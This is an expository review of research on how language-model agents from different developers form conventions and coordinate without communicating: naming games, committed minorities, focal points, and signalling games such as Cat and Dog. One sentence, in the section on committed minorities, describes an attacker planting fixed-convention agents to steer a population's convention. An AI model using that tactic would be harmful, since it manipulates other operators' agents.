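The number of agents a company runs can influence which side gets the better role. In models by O'Connor and the philosopher Justin Bruner, members of a minority meet members of the majority more often than the reverse, so they learn faster how to deal with them. When yielding is the safer choice at first, the minority learns to yield before the majority does, and the majority then learns to expect it. A small developer's agents could give way to a large developer's just because there are fewer of them.

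### Two populations that grow up apart

Suppose two companies each let a fleet of lift robots evolve a code in its own buildings. Both fleets reach perfect communication, but each is equally likely to arrive at either of two codes. Half the time, the fleets have opposite codes, and their robots will fail every time they meet. Agreement is even less likely with more lifts. With n states and n signals there are n! perfect codes, so if all are equally likely, two fleets will agree one time in 6 with three lifts and one time in 120 with five.

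Now suppose that fleets with opposite codes start sharing buildings, that all the robots meet at random, and that none can tell who made its partner. If company A owns 60% of the robots, A's robots succeed 60% of the time and B's only 40%. Overall, 52% of meetings succeed, where previously all of them did. Because more than half the population uses A's code, the replicator equation predicts that it will spread until everyone uses it. How good the code is, or how long B's fleet has used its own, makes no difference. The spread is slower when the lead is narrow, and reaching 99% takes about 1.7 times as long from 51% as from 60%.

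Fleets seldom mix so completely, and robots that mostly meet their own kind can keep a minority code. Suppose that each robot has a share h of its meetings with robots from its own company and the rest at random. B's robots, at 40% of the population, do better to keep their code if

h + 0.4(1 − h) > 0.6(1 − h),

which is true once h exceeds one-sixth. A modest amount of separation is therefore enough for both codes to survive, and robots from different companies will go on misunderstanding each other. If robots can see who made their partner, they could also learn both codes and use the one that suits each partner. This would make every meeting a success without ever producing a common code.

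### Naming games with language models

Language models differ from the agents in these theories because they already have preferences from their training and respond to their past in complicated ways. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether language models would still form conventions, using the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name.

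A typical population had 24 agents, all running the same model, and ten single-letter names to choose from. At every step, two random agents each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the scores. The prompts did not mention a population, and the list of letters appeared in a new random order each time.

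Agents running each of the four models agreed on a common name. Those running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 did so within 15 rounds, while those running the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also agreed, as did agents choosing among all 26 letters. These models are now very old, but the process closely resembled the theory, in which several names are about equally popular at first and then one becomes dominant.

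Changing partners helps a convention form. In a test of Llama 3.1 with two letters, Q and M, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a successful first meeting and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one. Two agents that met only each other would usually both switch after a mismatch, so they would match on the second try only about 5% of the time. In a population, the next partner is someone else, and switching helps spread whichever letter is more common.

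Ashery and colleagues also found that the models did not choose between tied names as evenly as the theory assumes. With no memory, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By their third meeting they picked it 56.3% of the time, and most populations then settled on M. The bias came from how the agents interpreted their experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time, but an agent with the letters swapped in its history chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing a single agent before it had met any others would not have revealed this preference.

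Such biases can help agents from the same developer coordinate, because separate populations of one model will often settle on the same name. They can help or hurt coordination between agents from different developers, because different models favoured different names. Flint, Aiello and colleagues later found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) that interaction can amplify a model's individual preferences, create new ones or override them, and that the outcome depends on group size. A developer therefore cannot reliably predict a large fleet's convention from a small trial.

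*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), a newer test of twelve models, shows how strong shared preferences can be. Six of the models reached a convention within 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the researchers' rule could detect one. In the records for five of these, agents matched in every one of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list, so they had hardly any tie left to settle by experience. With ten names to choose from, agents without a common preference would match one time in ten at first.

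### How many agents it takes to change a name

Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always used a different name from the established one. Because ordinary agents see only a small sample, such a committed minority can succeed with less than half the population, whereas it would need half in the replicator model.

Suppose each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and uses the name that most of them used. If a quarter of a large population is committed to a new name, about 10% of the ordinary agents will have met at least three committed ones and will switch. This makes the new name more common, so more agents switch, until everybody uses it. If only 15% are committed, the switching stops when about a fifth of the population uses the new name. Under this simple rule, the tipping point is between 16% and 17% committed.

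In experiments with people, a convention changed once about 25% of the group was committed to a new one. For the language models in Ashery and colleagues' experiments, this threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on whether it had a bias towards the new name. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned a disfavoured name without any committed agents. In the 2026 test of twelve models, two switched conventions when 20% of the agents were committed, and five needed 30% or more. Two others kept their convention at every share tested.

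Agents that cannot adapt act as a committed minority, even if nobody intends them to. If company A's robots learn and company B's run fixed software, B's convention can spread to all the robots even if far fewer than half are B's. An attacker could cause this deliberately by adding agents that always use the same convention.

### Mixing models from several developers

Two studies from 2026 put different models into one population, which is a closer test of what would happen when agents from different developers meet. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each model its own label, a meaningless five-letter string, and filled its agents' memories with 20 copies of it. The agents then met at random, and in each meeting one agent said a label and the other added it to its memory. The prompts neither asked the agents to agree nor offered a reward for agreeing.

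Most of these populations mixed larger and smaller models from one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. In all seven families tested, the label of the most capable model won most often. With 12 agents of a larger model and 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. The simple replicator equation predicts an equal chance for each label when the population is evenly split.

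Minegishi and colleagues explain the result with a modified replicator equation, in which a label's growth depends on its share multiplied by a weight for the model that introduced it. Models with higher weights repeat the most common label in their memory more consistently, so a few unfamiliar labels affect them less. With two labels, the share a label needs to win moves from one-half to w₂/(w₁ + w₂), where w₁ is the weight of the model that introduced it and w₂ is the weight of the other model. The fitted weights were 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest, so the largest model's label would tend to win once about 42% of the population used it.

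Minegishi and colleagues also mixed three models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models' labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, and the researchers could not conclude that any model had more influence than the others. This suggests that agents from different developers can give up their own labels and agree on one, and that chance largely decides which when the models are about equally capable.

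Agents don't always settle on a single convention. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, ran naming games with small and fairly old models from three developers: Qwen, Yi and TinyLlama. When ten agents all ran the same version of Yi and could remember past meetings, they agreed on a name in 17 of 18 runs with random partners. A mixed population of two Yi, two TinyLlama and six Qwen agents of different sizes repeatedly ended up split by model family, with eight agents using one name and two using another.

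The split persisted even though the agents met often. Under each of three ways of pairing them, Yi agents saw a non-Yi partner use a different name roughly a thousand times over three runs, but adopted that name next time in only 1.5% to 3% of cases. The other agents rarely copied Yi either. When Saab and Abdallah showed Yi three past meetings that all used the same name, Yi ranked that name first in only 37 of 60 tests, whereas the Qwen models always did. The theory assumes that agents move towards whatever works, and some combinations of models evidently do so too weakly to settle on one name.

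Mixed populations did worse when the researchers paired agents with partners that had similar preferences, as the calculation for the two fleets would suggest. They did not reach a common name in any of 27 runs, even though every agent had a partner in every round.

Conventions could also break down after they had formed. With memory and a suitable way of choosing partners, every population of Qwen2.5-14B reached full agreement and later left it, and fewer than half of the runs ended in agreement. The 32B version left it in only 3 of 72 runs. The smaller model gave too much weight to its latest experience. When the most recent of its last five records showed a different name from the other four, it preferred the most recent name 68.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the larger model. In terms of Young's model, a single mistake was often enough to change the smaller model's reply.

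### Conventions between companies' agents

All these processes depend on agents meeting repeatedly, finding out what happened, and remembering it. In Saab and Abdallah's experiments, none of the 45 single-model runs without memory ended in agreement. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) had two GPT-5.4-mini agents invent signals in a Lewis game, and found that how the agents stored past rounds shaped the code they developed. Agents that start every task with an empty record cannot build a convention this way, however often their developers' products meet. Neither can agents that meet only once, as in the Cat and Dog signalling test that Hayler and colleagues gave to several companies' models.

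A developer could keep a record of its agents' failed meetings and update the whole fleet in response. But then two companies would each be changing an entire fleet at once, rather than thousands of robots changing one at a time. If their lift robots use opposite codes and each company adopts the other's code in its next release, the robots will still fail every time they meet. The companies could avoid this by having the smaller fleet switch, which is a role convention based on a difference that both may be able to see. This works only if both companies follow that rule and agree on which fleet is smaller.

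## Do models from different developers choose alike when they should, and differently when they should?

Agents that meet only once have no time to develop a convention, but they may already share names for their options. If two language models each have to name a city and both answer "Paris", they have matched without exchanging a message. The same similarity makes it harder to coordinate when they have to name different cities, as in the narrow tunnel.

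### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling asked his students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they couldn't communicate with the stranger beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Any other place and time would have worked just as well if both people had chosen it. Schelling introduced the term "focal point" for such answers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

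People can arrive at a focal point in several ways. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) uses "primary salience" for what comes first to a person's own mind and "secondary salience" for what that person expects to come to their partner's mind. With Schelling salience, the person looks for a choice that would seem natural to anyone trying to coordinate. For example, someone who has to match a stranger on a positive number might think of 7 first but say 1, because counting starts there.

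Focal points seem to work best in exact ties. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, 2008) found that people often coordinated on a salient label when payoffs were equal, but that labels lost much of their effect when payoffs were even slightly asymmetric. So if two companies' agents each earned a little more at a different meeting place, they might no longer both choose a famous station.

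### Sixteen models and twelve questions

Ballestero and colleagues tested how far language models share such focal points. They asked models 12 open questions, such as "name a city", "name a colour" and "name a letter", and told them either to give any valid answer, to give the same answer as another player, or to give a different one. They didn't offer a list of options because language models tend to favour the first ones listed.

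In November 2025, they put each question to 16 models from seven developers, 50 times with each instruction. The instructions to match or differ described the other player only as "another LLM". They also recruited 301 people in the United States, who each answered all 12 questions under one of the instructions and could earn a bonus of $1. The agreement rate is the probability that two independently chosen answers are the same. Its averages over the 12 questions were:

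| Instruction | A model and its own copy | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the other player | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Differ from the other player | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Making the same choice counts as success when the players have to match and as failure when they have to differ. Two different models succeeded 53% of the time at matching and 91% at differing. A model and its copy succeeded 72% of the time at matching and 73% at differing, while two people succeeded 31% of the time at matching and 96% at differing.

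The middle column comes closest to a meeting between agents from different developers. Of the 120 possible pairs of different models, 107 combine models from two developers, although three of DeepSeek's four models were built on models from Meta or Alibaba. All 16 models, which include Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, are old by now, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

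Telling the models to match changed which numbers they chose but had little effect on which car makers they named. When asked only for a positive number, they answered 7 in 37% of cases and 1 in 6%. When they also had to match, 79% of their answers were 1. They named Toyota 92% of the time without the instruction to match and 98% of the time with it.

When the models had to choose the same letter, they split between two sensible options. 50% of their answers were E, the most common letter in English text, and 46% were A, the first letter of the alphabet. Two answers drawn at random from the models' answers would agree only about 47% of the time. People would agree about 54% of the time, because 73% of them chose A. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* warns of this kind of failure, in which competent agents differ on what stands out.

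Shared circumstances can also provide a focal point. When people had to choose the same month as each other, they most often chose November, the month in which they took part, while the models most often chose January.

Trying to match sometimes lowered agreement. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time when they could give any answer, but only 79% when they had to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Microsoft's Phi-4 showed smaller drops, possibly because these models all had a strong default answer already and looking for an obvious choice led them to consider others.

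### When everyone picks the same unusual answer

When the models had to differ, they avoided common answers but often chose the same uncommon ones. A third of their letters were Q, more than a quarter of their colours were teal, and Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up a sixth of their cities. "Pick something unusual" is a poor rule for two similar agents because they tend to find the same things unusual. Two letters drawn from all the models' answers would match about 15% of the time, compared with 4% if the models had chosen evenly from the alphabet.

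The models usually described a suitable strategy in their reasoning. Ballestero and colleagues used another language model to classify this reasoning. The share of responses that described choosing an obvious answer for the partner's sake was 68 percentage points higher when the models had to match than when they were told to give any answer. The share that described choosing something obscure rose by the same amount when they had to differ. The answers themselves changed much less. Agreement between copies rose by 14 points when they had to match and fell by 31 when they had to differ.

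Models also varied widely in how well they differed from their copies. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time when they had to differ, about as often as under the other two instructions. Without this model, the average agreement between copies would fall from 27% to 23%. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with its copies agreeing 11% of the time. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were generally better at differing than those that did not, but about equally good at matching.

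### The trade-off between matching and differing

Pairs of models that agreed more often when they could give any answer also tended to agree more often when told to match and when told to differ. This explains why pairing a model with a different one instead of a copy of itself lowered success at matching by 19 percentage points but raised success at differing by 18. A company that builds its agents on another company's model should expect them to make the same choices as the other company's agents more often, both when the agents need to match and when they need to differ.

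Developers can shift this balance by changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. At the lowest, copies agreed more often under all three instructions, which helped them match but made it harder to differ. At the highest, agreement fell under all three, but not by a statistically significant amount. Even then, the models were worse than people at differing and better at matching.

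Randomising more directly worked much better. Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers, then showed it the list and asked it to pick one at random. With this method, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time and different models agreed 4% of the time. When only one of the two players used the method and the other just tried to differ, copies agreed 4% of the time and different models 3%. These results are in line with the rates that an agent can guarantee itself by choosing evenly, and they show that a developer can reduce clashes without the other developer's help. A random number generator should do even better, because the models did not choose evenly from their lists.

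Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average. Agreement rose by about two points when the models were supposed to choose alike and fell by about two points when they were supposed to choose differently, and both changes could have been chance. However, the models that did not write out their reasoning first improved significantly at choosing differently.

Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make the models more varied by having them answer as 50 of the human participants, with their ages, occupations and education. This made the models' choices more like people's, but it did not help different models choose differently, and it made them worse at choosing alike. Tailoring agents to their users may therefore not stop the agents from making the same choice when they need to differ.

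### Copies with a player number

Two more recent studies examined diverging tasks more closely, mostly using copies of a single model. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play one-round games against their own copies, without exchanging messages. Each copy saw the payoffs, knew that the other player was running the same model, and gave a probability for each of its two to ten options. The researchers rotated the options' labels between trials so that models couldn't succeed by favoring the first option listed.

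The score compares each result with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. In the simplest diverging game, two players choose between two options and are rewarded only if they choose differently. A score of 0 in this game means they succeed half the time, as they would by tossing coins, and −0.5 means they succeed only a quarter of the time.

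The two models that ran on their developers' servers did very well. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the diverging game. Several of the 11 smaller models did well in games that rewarded similar choices but scored below −0.5 in the diverging game. For example, Gemma 3 12B was among the best of the smaller models in the stag hunt but did much worse than coin tossing when it had to differ from its copy. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

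GPT-5.6 Luna's score in the diverging game means that something must have distinguished its copies. In the simplest version of the game, two players that use the same probabilities cannot score above 0, however well they reason. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2", and if each copy saw its number, a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would have broken the tie. They state in their discussion that the copies had no player index, but they do not print the prompts. The payoff table could also have distinguished the copies if one had to choose a row and the other a column. The result is therefore good evidence that some models can use a small difference between players, but it does not show that they can choose differently without one. If the smaller models were given the same difference, they failed to use it.

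Copies can also learn to use such numbers over several rounds. In *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025), copies in a ring repeatedly chose between two colours, each trying to differ from its neighbours. The rings had an odd number of places, so at least one pair always had to clash, but the agents could still minimise clashes. Copies of OpenAI's o3 stopped switching back and forth together when some of them began to wait before changing colour. In a small trial with three agents, GPT-5.1 instead proposed that the agent with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. An agent from another developer might follow the opposite rule.

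### One division of work for both tasks

*Theory of Scene* used a test called DivvyBench to find out whether the same agents could match and differ as the task required. Two agents have ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, and each picks a target at every step without sending messages. In the diverging version, an agent gets a target only if its partner picks a different one. In the matching version, both must pick the same target at the same step. A mixed version contains both kinds of target. The pair succeeds only if it collects all eight.

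One agent received the role name "Leader" and the other "Follower". The names alone did not help, because they identified the agents without specifying which targets each should take. In the researchers' first trials, with copies of one model at temperature 0, no pair completed the diverging task. Both agents picked the target that seemed most obvious, collided, and then revised their choices in the same way.

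A higher temperature sometimes made the agents pick different targets, but it also made them worse at matching. For agents that choose independently from the same probabilities, the usual limit of (n−1)/n applies, so with eight targets they pick different ones at most 7/8 of the time. If they succeed, six targets remain, then four, then two. The chance of collecting all eight in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most

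7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27.

This limit is less serious because the agents have ten steps. If one agent chose among the remaining targets with equal probability, and its partner always picked one of those targets too, the pair would collect all eight within ten steps about 98% of the time, whatever rule the partner followed. Raising the temperature does not make agents choose this randomly. At temperature 1, agents without role names completed only 11% of the diverging episodes, even with the researchers' best method. Random choice would also be useless in the matching task, where the agents must pick the same target eight times in at most ten steps.

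Asking each agent to predict its partner's next move did not solve both tasks either. If two copies each expect the other to take the red ball, both take the blue one to avoid a collision, and so they collide. The agents' predictions were right only about 30% of the time in the diverging task and more than 90% of the time in the matching task, but agents that made no predictions did even better in the matching task.

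The researchers' own method, also called Theory of Scene, asks each agent to work out one division of the work for the whole team:

1. The agent describes the current scene.
2. It decides whether the roles and the scene already assign each agent its own part of the work.
3. It decides whether the agents must take a target together, split the targets between them, or work on successive stages.
4. It derives a division of the work from these answers and takes the part that belongs to its role.

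For example, both agents can use the order in which the scene lists the balls. If they must match, both take the first ball. If they must differ, the Leader takes the first and the Follower takes the second. The same order works for both tasks because the agents use their roles only when they must differ.

The main experiment used copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B, in 150 episodes of each version. Success rates for four of the seven methods were:

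| Method | Diverging | Matching | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the scene | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Pick what stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Predict the partner | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
| Derive a division from role and scene | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The second method used a prompt from *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that asks for a focal point. Agents given this prompt were much worse at matching than agents that just acted on the scene. When no ball stands out, two agents looking for a special one may choose different balls for different reasons. If they don't look for one, they can both take the first ball on the list.

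Removing the step that decides whether to match, split or take turns reduced the success rate to 83% in the diverging version, 76% in the matching version and 18% in the mixed version. An agent therefore gains little from a good rule for each task if it cannot tell which task it faces.

### How much the labels contribute

The agents still depended on labels to divide the work. The researchers used the same method at temperature 0 and changed only the role names. With "Leader" and "Follower", the agents completed every diverging episode. With "A0" and "A1", they completed 93%. When both had the same description, they completed fewer than 1%, as Angluin's result about identical deterministic programs would predict. They completed every matching episode in all three cases.

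Both pairs of names distinguish the agents equally well, but "Leader" and "Follower" also suggest that the leader goes first. The models could have learned this convention from human text before they were given the task.

The agents also used the names of the targets. When the researchers shuffled one agent's list, "the first ball" no longer referred to the same ball for both agents, and the other methods matched successfully in at most 20% of episodes. Agents using Theory of Scene still succeeded in 92%, often because they sorted the targets alphabetically by name. This could fail if the two agents' software named the balls in different languages.

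### Teams of different models

Most of these results concern copies of the same model, but an appendix to *Theory of Scene* pairs Qwen3.5-35B with Google's Gemma 4 26B. When both used the method, they completed every episode in all three versions. Without it, mixed pairs that predicted their partner's moves succeeded in 84% of episodes on average, compared with 71% for two copies of the Qwen model.

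For prediction to work, the partner also had to be capable. When the researchers paired Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from the same developer, agents that predicted each other did no better than copies of the larger model. With Theory of Scene, this pair still averaged 98%.

In the tests with two models, both agents received the same instructions for dividing the work, as if two companies had agreed on a method in advance but not on who takes which target. In another test, only one agent used Theory of Scene. The pairs averaged 97% when the partner acted on the scene and 98% when it tried to predict the first agent's moves. This is encouraging for a developer that cannot change the other company's agent. However, both agents in this test ran the same Qwen model, and no test paired agents that differed in both model and method.

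The researchers also assigned the agents' roles. Companies could do the same if their agents worked in one warehouse under one operator, but two cars that meet on a road have nobody to assign their roles.

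## Do models notice when a signal has no agreed meaning?

Two agents that can see the same options, such as a list of cities or a row of coloured balls, often coordinate by picking one that stands out to both. Signals are harder, because nothing about a signal such as a lit lamp shows what it refers to. Agents that meet only once have to notice that they have no convention and look for a plan that doesn't need one. Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models from several developers do this. Their study is the most direct so far of whether such agents can coordinate without a shared convention.

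### A light that could mean either animal

Their main test is the Cat and Dog game, on which Forkel and colleagues based their light-switch example. Alice again sees a cat or a dog, and can signal to Bob with the light at no penalty or quit for 1 point. She has to remove a wall to show him the animal, with a penalty of 5 points in this version. Bob then either guesses, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quits for 0.5 points.

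If Alice removes the wall, Bob can't go wrong, so the team earns 10 − 5 = 5. If both players use the same code for the light, they earn 10. But there are two codes, "on means cat" and "on means dog", and the payoffs favour neither. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will read the light as she intends with probability p. If he guesses, signalling is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

which is 0 when p is one-half. It beats removing the wall only when p is above three-quarters. Bob faces a similar choice when he sees only the light, and should quit unless he is at least 52.5% sure what it means.

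*Off-Belief Learning*, which introduced the game, reported that self-play agents earned 10 with about half of their partners from other runs and lost 10 with the rest, while agents trained with off-belief learning earned 5 every time.

### Two natural codes

Hayler and colleagues told the language models how the test would pair them with partners and asked them to play in a way that would work well across those pairings. Pairs of different models still averaged well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed themselves.

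In one game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code and that removing the wall was very safe. It still chose "on means cat", reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read the light as a warning, concluded that the "natural convention" was "on means dog", and didn't consider quitting. Gemini used its own code so consistently that it coordinated well with copies of itself.

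Hayler and colleagues asked each model for the same move 100 times to find out what it usually does. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light whichever animal they saw, which gives Bob no information under any code. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking took "on" to mean cat and "off" to mean dog, so it would misread a copy of itself playing Alice about half the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe plan. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice, and they quit as Bob if they saw only a signal.

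If a model has a stable idea of which code is natural, it should be able to earn 10 points with a copy of itself. The researchers therefore told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This made them signal more often but didn't give them a consistent code. GPT-5.2, which had removed the wall about 75% of the time, now did so about 5% of the time and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo had removed the wall more than 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but now did so about half the time.

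Changing the wording without changing the payoffs also affected the models' choices. When the signals were a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off", GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to quit as Alice.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

An appendix reports tests of newer models with different limits on how much they could reason before acting. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at the lowest limit but removed it 74% of the time at the highest. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only from 6% to 11%, far below the older GPT-5.2. In a separate small test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose predecessor had relied on the light, scored exactly 5 as Alice with each of four partners, the same score an agent that always removes the wall would get.

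GPT-5 mini's average score with its own copies fell from 3.23 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.86 at the highest, because it more often invented a shared convention and assumed that its partner would follow it. Grok 4.1 Fast showed no clear trend. Qwen3-14B and OLMo, which did well with reasoning on, did worse with it switched off entirely. All these models now have successors, and the results give developers little reason to assume that a more capable model will recognise when a code is arbitrary.

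The models may fail because they don't realise that the players have no shared code, or because they reason badly about how their partner will read the light. Hayler and colleagues think both contribute, but their experiments can't separate the two. The models were also reluctant to accept a certain loss of 5 points. *Theory of Scene* found a related pattern among copies of one model. The agents' predictions of each other agreed when one target clearly stood out but differed when several stood out equally, because each agent resolved the ambiguity on its own.

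A model has some reason to expect its partner to share its code, since both have learned from similar text. But the light is worth using only if the partner reads it correctly more than 75% of the time, and different models in Ballestero and colleagues' study matched 53% of the time, though on another task.

### Programs written in advance

The models discussed so far were what Hayler and colleagues call text agents, which learn their role, read what has happened and choose one action at a time. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program for both players before the game starts. In cross-play, one program controls the first player and a different program controls the second. Developers already use language models to write control programs for robots, so two companies' systems could realistically interact this way.

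Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each wrote six programs for every game. The table shows the average scores in six of the games and what the agents could have earned with a safe plan that needs no code.

| Game | Safe plan | Two halves of one program | Two programs by one model | Programs by two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
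| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Repeated signalling | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Narrow tunnel | – | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |
| Brittle Bridge | – | −184.61 | −86.34 | −146.85 |

In Cat and Dog, each program nearly always worked with its own other half, but programs from different models did about as well together as blind guessing. Pairing separate programs by the same model would not always have revealed this problem. GPT-5.2's programs averaged 9.54 with each other and Gemini's averaged a perfect 10, but with other models' programs they averaged −3.03 and −1.63. A developer therefore needs to test its agent with other companies' models, because separate runs of its own model may all give the signals the same meaning.

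### Why alphabetical order fails

Many of these programs tried to break the tie by putting the animals and the signals in order and matching the first with the first. Cat comes before dog, so the first signal should mean cat. But the programs disagreed about which signal came first. Some put "on" before "off", as in the everyday phrase "on/off", so that the light meant cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so that darkness meant cat. (Strict alphabetical order also puts "off" first.)

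Even if both agents start with "on", the light would mean cat to an agent that reads the rules in English and dog to one that reads them in German, where *Hund* comes before *Katze* alphabetically.

A ten-round version of the game offers more ways to disagree. Alice has to tell Bob which of two levers is correct, blue or red, by showing a square or a circle. The instructions list the levers as blue, red and the signals as square, circle. The most common strategies from three models were:

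- Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order of the lists, so a square meant blue.
- Gemini 3 Pro sorted both lists alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. It chose this rule because it doesn't depend on how a prompt happens to list the options.
- DeepSeek V3.2 had Alice reveal the first lever at a cost, after which a square meant "the same as last time" and a circle meant "changed".

Programs from different models averaged about 25 points over the ten rounds, half of what they would have earned by revealing the lever every time. After a wrong guess, Bob could have noticed that he was misreading the signals and reversed how he read them, but Grok's program, for example, ignored all earlier rounds.

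In a harder version, Alice presses one of two buttons, and random wiring that neither player knows determines which signal Bob sees. Alphabetical order can't tell Bob what a signal means, so he has to learn it. Programs from different models averaged 51 points here, twice as many as in the easier version, although the averages varied a lot between models. In Gemini's program, for example, Bob quits in the first round, sees which lever was correct and uses that to interpret later signals.

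Alphabetical order did work in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. The first player receives card 1 or card 2 and plays A, B or C. The second player sees this move and its own card, then responds. Playing B guarantees 8 if the partner responds sensibly. The players can earn 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal its card, but again there are two opposite codes. Almost all the programs used A for 1 and C for 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53. Methods such as other-play, which cannot use this ordering, would earn only 8.

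Unlike "on" and "off", numbers and letters each have one familiar order. But that shared order was much less reliable for text agents. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 earned nothing in about a fifth of their games and averaged just under 8, slightly less than the safe plan earns.

The same ordering did harm in the original Tiny Hanabi, where the payoffs favour one code. The players can earn 10 every time only if the first player uses A for card 2 and C for card 1. GPT-5.2 worked this out, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose A for 1 and B for 2, and called it natural and memorable. Programs from different models averaged 6.48, although every pair could have scored 8 by playing B. So a rule that breaks ties well can cause failures when some agents apply it where there is no tie.

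### Who goes first?

The narrow tunnel has no signals and no safe plan, so it tests tie-breaking more directly. Each program has access to both agents' directions, left or right, and can use them to decide which agent goes first. In the programs that Hayler and colleagues print, Claude Opus 4.5's program makes the agent heading right wait, while GPT-5.2's gives that agent priority. When Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT's controls the other, both agents wait. When the programs swap places, both agents try to enter the middle tile and neither moves.

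Programs from the same model could clash too. Claude's programs lost only 5 points with their own other half but averaged −68.33 when paired with each other, which is consistent with two of the three pairs getting stuck for 100 turns. Text agents did much better when paired with copies of themselves. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −5.58 and GPT-5.2 −8.92, and they almost never got stuck. The researchers did not test text agents from two different developers in the tunnel, which would be the closest match to cars meeting on a road.

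Brittle Bridge poses a similar problem. Two agents must cross from the same side, and the bridge collapses, with a penalty of 1,000 points, if both stay on it for more than one turn. Grok's program made player 0 the leader. GPT-5.2's made each agent wait for a random time so that one would eventually enter first, which breaks the tie in the same way as tossing coins. GPT's programs lost an average of 24 points with programs from other models, while the other four models' programs lost between 121 and 270. Randomness may explain much of this advantage, since it works without agreement on who leads.

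Two programs can even do better together than either does with its own copy. In a ten-round lever game, two players choose among five identical levers, each seeing them under its own random numbering. By Haller and Crawford's reasoning, two players using the best common rule would match in about 8.7 rounds. Claude's programs matched in only 2.3 rounds with their own other half. One of its rules was to start on lever 1 and, after a mismatch, follow the partner if the partner's lever has a higher number, but otherwise stay. This fails as follows:

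1. Both players start on what they see as lever 1. If these are different levers, each sees its partner on a higher number.
2. Both follow, so they swap levers.
3. Each now sees its partner on lever 1, so both stay where they are and never match.

DeepSeek's rule was to copy the partner's last choice after every mismatch, so two players using it would swap levers forever after a mismatch. But when one player uses Claude's rule and the other uses DeepSeek's, Claude's player keeps its lever in the third round while DeepSeek's switches to it, and they match from then on. Their developers could not have planned this coordination, which results from the difference between the rules.

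### Signals that carry their own meaning

Models are much better at reading a signal when the situation gives it a meaning. In one game, Bob has a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice knows which. Her jumping helps the team only if Bob releases a trampoline, so she can jump to signal that he should pull the lever. Several of the models wrote programs that found this plan, while standard training methods usually get stuck with Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling the lever.

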